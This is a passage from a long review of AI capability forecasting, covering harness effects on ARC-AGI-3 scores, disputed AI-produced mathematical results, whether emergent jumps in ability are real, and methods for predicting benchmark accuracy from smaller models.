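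Scores then rose within months. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between actions.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
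| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The dispute about harnesses began in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose nearly fivefold. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but ruled out software made for the test. The foundation now reports results with both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has saved, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the older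 model's 7.8 percent, although the fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent.

Even the lower figure is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot handle new games. ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. At launch the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to beat than a median. Still, the March scores would not have led anyone to expect a machine to learn these games in fewer moves than most people by September.

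Other developers soon caught up, and by November ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent. The same table gives some support to Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. A forecaster who relied on its puzzle score would have badly overestimated its score on the games, though the table doesn't list the harness used for each result.

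Astra's results also don't refute Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The action count leaves out what Astra learned before the game began. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes earlier experience into account, and a model that has trained on much of the internet, and perhaps practised on many games, starts with far more experience than a person does. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

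The foundation does not call Astra generally intelligent, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always respond to an action in the same way. Self-play worked for Go under the same conditions.

### Mathematics that was not in the training data

New mathematics is a stricter test of whether human data limits what models can do, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, but it is hard to establish that no proof exists. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This was useful work, but it fitted the sceptics' view that models stay close to human data. Three months later Terence Tao judged that AI had solved another of the problems, number 728, more or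 less on its own, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that available models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI then tried the problems with a model still in training and believed at least six of its proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found a possible gap in one of them.

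On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and carries a million-dollar prize. A month later it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and that their claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The Navier–Stokes attempt used a large group of agents, but nearly every new result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

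Outsiders have checked only part of the collection. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the collection, but they include only problems that someone found quickly, and the true share with problems could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

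About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so readers can rely on that check instead of trusting the model or OpenAI. But Lean only confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses the famous problem and whether the written paper contains the same argument. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

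The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If they are right, the Navier–Stokes result is closer to human work than it looks, but the allegation doesn't extend to the hundreds of other results. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect that the model posed them itself.

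A model trained on human text has gone beyond what people had worked out, unless most of the formalised results state the wrong theorem or had already been published. LeCun's argument from accumulating errors also looks weaker. A model that never recovered from mistakes would need an error rate below seven per million tokens to have even a 50 percent chance of completing a 100,000-token proof without an error. More likely, models find and repair their mistakes, or developers run many attempts and keep the best. Either would defeat the argument wherever someone can check the result.

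### Where nobody can check cheaply

The sceptics' claims hold up better on tasks that lack the quick, definite feedback of Go, ARC-AGI-3 and formal proof, such as factual recall. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes an index from −100 to +100 that rewards knowledge and penalises confident wrong answers. The best model scored 54 in November. If each wrong answer cancelled a right one, a model would score 54 by answering 70 of 100 questions correctly, getting 16 wrong and declining the rest. This supports Marcus's claim that high ability and unreliability can coexist, but not his stronger claim that networks fail as soon as they leave their training data, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's record in unfamiliar games.

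OpenAI says its model failed to solve thousands of problems, but it has not released them. Sutherland wants the company to do so. Until it does, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problems the model cannot solve, or predict from a problem's description whether the model will solve it.

LeCun's claim about the physical world remains mostly untested, because none of these tests required a machine to handle an object it had never seen. A household robot that learned to work in an unfamiliar kitchen as quickly as Astra learned an unfamiliar game would be evidence against the claim, particularly if the robot had been trained mostly on text.

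The mathematical results offer some support for Narayanan and Kapoor. The model used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on each result, while experts may need months to review a single major proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced that it is correct. Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratories, factories or patients, human reading speed now limits how quickly anyone can use what the machines produce. That limit would ease if mathematicians accepted formal proofs they had not understood, but many are reluctant to.

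## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real

Those who think capabilities are unpredictable rely heavily on skills that seem to appear all at once, such as GPT-3's three-digit addition. If these jumps are real, a developer who extrapolates from the scores of small models will be wrong about which skills a larger model has and when each one appears. But the jumps may come from how researchers grade answers, in which case better grading may make the same skills predictable.

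### Two flat curves that rise

Most of the debate uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

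One of their curves shows scores on an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came at 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

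Another curve plots scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. But Google's PaLM, without those changes, scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters and used about an eighth of the compute. Because there was no model in between, it is unclear from the curve whether the improvement was abrupt or spread over that range.

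The scale at which a skill appears also differs between model families, so a forecast based on one family can be wrong for another. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance, while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model did not, although both were larger and had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

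### How a score can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting a token right, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly. Suppose also that the answer has L tokens, that errors are independent, and that the test gives credit only if every token is right. The model then earns credit with probability p^L. The table shows the case L = 30.

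| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 55% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall by roughly half at each step. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the first model couldn't do the task at all and that the fourth had suddenly learned it. A short test strengthens this false impression, because the first model gets about one answer in 800 right and so has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero on 200 questions. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

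"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Grading the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each answer correct showed smooth improvement with size. Under the original all-or-nothing score, testing on many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

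Schaeffer and colleagues then examined a published list of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent of the cases came from just two scores: exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, and a multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. BIG-Bench often grades a task by several scores, so this concentration is stronger evidence that the scoring produces the jumps than it would be if nearly every task used only these two. They also produced apparent jumps deliberately. Small image networks that improved smoothly at reproducing pictures seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

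In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors are more cautious and deny having shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of metric explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought the metric only partly explained the jumps, because many of their examples were multiple-choice or similar tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer without mistakes.

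Multiple-choice grading can hide progress on a single question. If the probability a model gives the right option rises from 20 to 30 percent while a wrong option stays at 35, the grade remains zero. On a test with thousands of questions, however, the right option should become the most likely at different model sizes for different questions, so the average grade should rise gradually. A long flat stretch on a large multiple-choice test therefore needs further explanation.

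### When only a perfect answer is useful

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to users. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For someone who needs a perfect 30-token answer, the first model in the table is useless, while the fourth is right more than half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from the model.

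This reply shows that a jump in usefulness can be real, but not that it is unpredictable. A forecaster who knows how p is changing can calculate p^30. Predicting the logarithm of the score also helps, because ln(p^30) = 30 × ln p changes as smoothly as the loss. OpenAI used a logarithm this way when it predicted GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems. The forecast of p has to be accurate, though. If p turns out to be 0.96 instead of 0.95, the share of perfect answers is 29 percent instead of 21 percent.

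### Thresholds in the loss

A more serious challenge comes from tests on which performance stays flat even under smooth scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. They tested each model on twelve tasks about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Points from all three models fell on the same curves, which supports the earlier finding that models with equal loss have about equal abilities.

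Scores improved from the start on eight of the tasks. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in English and in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then regraded the two exams with smooth scores. The probability assigned to the right option stayed flat until the same loss threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but this did not mean that the models could answer more questions correctly. Lower Brier scores are better. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random averages 1.5, and it can halve that to 0.75 just by giving each option 25 percent. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. This matters for the Stanford argument because Schaeffer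 and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

Once above chance, scores on the exams rose gradually as the loss fell further, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The bend is still hard to predict for a forecaster who has seen only the flat part. Du and colleagues propose defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. A developer who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to find the model size at which the loss will reach it. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that crossed it, and the figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to models that are trained on different text or divide text into tokens differently.

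Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why performance can stay flat as models grow and then suddenly rise. They graded 56 language models on MMLU by the probability each gave to the right option, and sorted the test's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Below the scale at which overall performance takes off, performance on the easiest questions improved with scale and then got worse, while performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. These changes can cancel out. If accuracy on the easy half of a test went from 35 percent to 40 and back, while accuracy on the hard half went from 15 percent to 10 and back, the average would stay at 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The average starts to rise once larger models improve on both halves.

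One of the hardest questions is which way heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which is the way heat does flow, and only 18 percent to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They had apparently learned some physics but failed to account for the "doesn't", so what they had learned made them do worse than guessing.

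Wu and Lo used this pattern to make forecasts by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then extending the curves and averaging them. On MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian, this predicted the later rise better than fitting one S-shaped curve to the overall accuracy. However, they had located the threshold using the full results and chosen the type of curve after seeing the pattern, so this was not a real test of foresight. Sorting questions by how well small models did on them may also exaggerate the pattern, since some questions look easy or hard only by luck, and larger models will do closer to average on them. Still, the work suggests that results can contain usable information about a later rise even while average accuracy is flat.

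### Jumps during a training run

Researchers can also look for jumps within a single training run, where they can examine the network just before and just after. Olsson and colleagues did this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) for induction heads, the attention components that continue repeated text. In every language model they studied with more than one layer, the heads formed during a short window early in training. In the same window, the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a visible bump. When the researchers altered the architecture in ways that changed when the heads formed, the timing of the improvement changed to match. The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is weaker for large models.

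Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual skills in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For each of five sizes, they had ten training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability the model gave to the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. All ten runs learned the task at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

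Sudden jumps during training may explain some jumps across model sizes. If developers train every model for the same number of steps, training may end before small models jump but after large models do. A graph of final scores against size would then show a jump.

The skill depended on attention patterns that formed at the same time as the jump. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns, for up to 16 attention heads, from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. The earlier model then did nearly as well as the later one, so most of what it needed for the task must already have been in place. The metric argument is harder to apply here because the answer is a single token and the researchers measured its probability. Early progress can still be hard to see, though, because a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 to 0.01 is a large, steady reduction in loss but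 looks flat on an ordinary graph of probability.

A jump in ability can be abrupt and still come at a predictable time, at least in a network simple enough to analyse. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified setting, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling a long input makes the wait about four times as long. Nobody has a similar formula for when a large language model will learn to pass an exam.

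### Runs that differ only by chance

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can be misleading. They trained small transformers, using 200 random seeds at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

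Suppose a successful training run scores 90 percent, a failed one scores zero, and 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 9 to 81 percent. A developer who trains one model of each size might get 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90, and would conclude that the skill appears at the fourth size. Another developer using the same recipe could get 0, 90, 0, 90 and 90. On a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

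The runs still formed two groups when the researchers used the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the split is not just a product of all-or-nothing grading. There was also a real minimum size. In one series of experiments, no model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three. But most three-layer runs still failed, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably have placed the minimum too high.

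Training a large language model dozens of times from scratch would cost too much. As a partial substitute, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some models scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. A model that scored near zero was not giving its answers in the required form, so the split largely reflected whether a model had learned the test's format. All runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around the guessing level or higher.

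The loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, while the loss on the training text varied smoothly across the runs. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' results if models with equal loss generally have equal ability, except near a threshold, where chance determines which runs have learned the skill. Du and colleagues trained only a few large models, so they probably would not have seen this.

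Averaging over many seeds does not always produce a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The question examples fitted two grammatical rules, and other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When the share of sentences favouring the correct English rule reached 10 percent, the average score over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. Even at higher shares, some runs learned the wrong rule and scored zero. The share of these sentences changed the odds of learning the correct rule fairly sharply, but chance still determined which rule a particular model learned.

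### How small jumps can add up to a smooth loss

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, networks learn individual skills abruptly, but the loss falls smoothly because it averages over many skills. The researchers call these skills quanta and assume that networks learn them in order of usefulness. They also assume that the share of the data that needs the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

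Suppose a network's loss is *b* on data whose quantum it has not learned and *a* on data whose quantum it has. After it has learned the first *n* quanta, its average loss is *a* plus (*b* − *a*) times the share of the data that depends on the remaining quanta. That share shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^α. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's size, so the loss falls toward *a* as a power law in size.

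For a toy case, let every question have a yes-or-no answer. Without the right skill the network can only guess, which gives a loss of 1 bit, and with the skill its loss is zero. Set α to 0.4 and let the list of skills go on forever:

| Skills learned | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills multiplies the loss by roughly 0.4. About one question in 2,000 needs the hundredth skill. When the network learns that skill, accuracy on those questions jumps from 50 to 100 percent, but the average loss falls only from 0.1278 to 0.1273. As with the three-digit sums, the drop is too small for a forecast of the average loss to reveal the jump in accuracy.

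A forecaster who knew how often the training data called for a skill could better predict when a network will learn it. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn each skill, it will learn the hundredth most common one after about two million questions. Under the theory, jumps are therefore predictable in principle, but nobody has a list of a language model's skills with the frequency of each.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks that satisfies these assumptions. In each subtask, the network had to find out which three of 100 bits mattered and whether their sum was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, usually the common ones first, while the average loss followed a power law. The results were noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network than when they varied the data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a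 network learned. This fits the later findings about seeds.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. A few tokens showed a single sharp drop, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta at once. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a gradual improvement could be a sum of small jumps or could be gradual throughout. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Researchers still use the theory. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for models trained on limited text.

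### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Both sides now accept that all-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and that some jumps might still be genuine. Schaeffer and colleagues say so themselves, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that smooth scores remove some jumps but not others. Small networks provide the best evidence for genuine jumps, because researchers can identify the mechanism that forms. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Researchers still don't know how many of the jumps in large language models are genuine, or whether anyone could forecast them from models that don't yet show them.

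An experiment to test whether sudden jumps are real would need many random seeds, several metrics and a forecast registered in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues compared metrics but not seeds. Zhao and colleagues compared both but did not register a forecast, and Wu and Lo made their forecasts after the results were known. Researchers could choose a set of tasks and train models at closely spaced sizes, with perhaps 80 seeds per size. They would record exact-match accuracy, the loss on the right answer and the probability of the right option relative to the others. Before training the larger models, they would publish a forecast of what share of runs will learn each skill and how well the successful runs will perform.

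If the loss on the right answer improves smoothly in every run and the forecast is accurate, the scoring created the jump. If the runs split into two groups and the forecast gets the share of successes right, the jumps are real but their probability is predictable. If the share of successes jumps and the forecast fails to predict it, the ability is emergent in the full sense Wei and colleagues intended. Ten runs would be too few to tell these outcomes apart. When half of all runs succeed, the share estimated from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for 80 runs.

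Training a billion-parameter model 80 times, at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 10^22 FLOP, or a tenth of the compute in Marin's largest Delphi run. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but nobody will train 80 copies of a model the size of GPT-4. For a skill near its threshold, the best available forecast for a model that large may be a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that the model learns the skill, and one training run isn't enough to check that probability.

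## Whether a particular skill can be forecast from smaller models

To publish a forecast before training a larger model, researchers need a way to predict its score from the results of small models. They have several methods, which they test on skills such as answering school science questions or solving maths word problems. Most predict a planned model's accuracy on one test, using smaller models built the same way. The methods work best when the small models already show some of the skill, but forecasts are least needed in those cases.

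### Two steps from compute to accuracy

A common method first predicts a score that changes smoothly and then converts it into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models on eight multiple-choice tests. The two models have 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. For the forecasts, the team trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. Together, the smaller models used less than 1 percent of the compute of the two large models.

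1. The first step predicts the task loss, which is the loss on the text of the correct answer divided by the answer's length. For each test, the team fitted Hoffmann's formula to the ladder's task losses, then used it to calculate the task loss of the planned model.
2. The second step converts the task loss, L, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy of a model with a very high task loss, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the task loss halfway up the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. The team fitted this curve to about 1,400 points, taken from checkpoints saved during each run as well as the finished models.

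On four of the tests, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points. Over all eight tests, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The method did worst on ARC, two sets of school science questions, because the first step overestimated the task loss, which made the second step underestimate the accuracy.

The second step can enlarge an error from the first, and forecasts are most sensitive to such errors when a skill is partly learned. On a four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.8, a model with a task loss of 0.80 gets 62.5 percent of questions right. If the first step had predicted a loss of 0.83, the forecast would have been 56.9 percent, nearly 6 points too low. At a task loss of 0.40, the same error of 0.03 would change the forecast only from 98.7 to 98.2 percent.

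The results also depend on the format of the test questions. Bhagia and colleagues compared the loss on the full text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. If a model has to reply with an option's letter instead, it typically does no better than guessing until it has several billion parameters. None of the ladder models was that large, so using the letter format for the same questions would have given the team almost nothing to fit.

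### A direct law for accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate score. Their formula relates accuracy, Q, to training compute, C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

The constants A and α differ from test to test. On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a four-option test, 25 percent therefore becomes 0 and 55 percent becomes 0.40. Suppose a model trained with 10^21 FLOP has a Q of 0.40 and α is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The formula then gives a Q of 0.56 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.69 at 10^23, which correspond to raw scores of 67 and 77 percent.

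Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then used it to predict twelve test scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors averaged 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In a separate comparison on the same models, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the accumulation of errors across its two steps.

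Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. The length of the extrapolation may explain part of the difference, since their 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy. Neither comparison shows which method works better for a long extrapolation from models that have barely begun to learn the skill.

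The direct method has an advantage on programming tasks because many different programs can solve the same problem, which leaves no single correct text on which to measure loss. The direct method can instead fit its law to the share of programs that pass the tests. But the law is specific to the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the law still fitted eight general tests, while performance on code and maths stayed at chance.

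### How many tasks improve smoothly

Researchers who report good forecasts have often selected which tasks to forecast beforehand. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, 2025) predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using runs with at most a twentieth of its compute. They picked these 17 from a collection of 46 because at least one small model scored 10 points or more above chance on each. They also warned that performance on individual tasks can be hard to predict.

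*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined all 46 tasks, most of them well-known tests, and plotted scores on each against the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend, so a forecaster would have had no reliable curve to extend.

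The share of all skills that anyone could forecast may differ from the 39 percent figure. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation, so a sharp S-shaped rise counted as irregular. Many of the tasks were also too hard for models of this size. The analysis used existing runs, and poor tuning of small models may have hidden some trends, as it can hide a scaling law for the loss. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

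They also found that the choice of validation text, the text on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed better. The CoQA scores were the same in both cases. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so a low loss on code is probably weaker evidence of question-answering ability for a RedPajama model than for a C4 model.

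Some of the irregularity comes from the experiment rather than from how models learn the skill. Scores on Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down as the loss changed in Gadre and colleagues' data, but followed a clean curve in data from another group, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

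### Why the wrong answers matter

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further source of irregularity in multiple-choice tests to the wrong options. A scaling law predicts how the probability of the correct answer changes, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which can rise or fall as models grow.

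Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, with nearly all the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, as a scaling law might predict. But the right option's share of their combined probability drops from 67 to 44 percent, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

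To see how common this is, the team measured the correlation between each question's score and training compute across the models in a family. On the harder ARC questions, when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When the team divided that probability by the total for all the options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40 percent. Accuracy was even less correlated with compute, and using the Brier score did not bring the correlation back up. The same pattern held in most of the five model families and twelve tests.

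In principle, a forecaster could also predict how much probability a model will give to the wrong options. Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate score that takes these options into account, with mixed results. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it reduced the error on the easier ARC set from 11.4 to 6.2 percent of the true score but raised the error on MMLU from 0.7 to 20.2 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the problem convincingly, but no remedy yet works on every test.

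### When every small model scores zero

Skills that no small model shows are the hardest to forecast. Suppose two models trained with 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP take a test of 200 questions. On one S-shaped curve, their true accuracies are 0.4 and 0.7 percent, so they would get about 0.8 and 1.3 questions right on average. On a steeper curve, their accuracies are 0.1 and 0.7 percent, for averages of 0.2 and 1.3. A single test could not distinguish these curves, yet at 10^23 FLOP, accuracy is 3 percent on the first and 73 percent on the second.

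*Hinted Scaling Laws*, a Stanford study, fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would get nearly everything right, but the model scored 12 percent, 88 points below the forecast.

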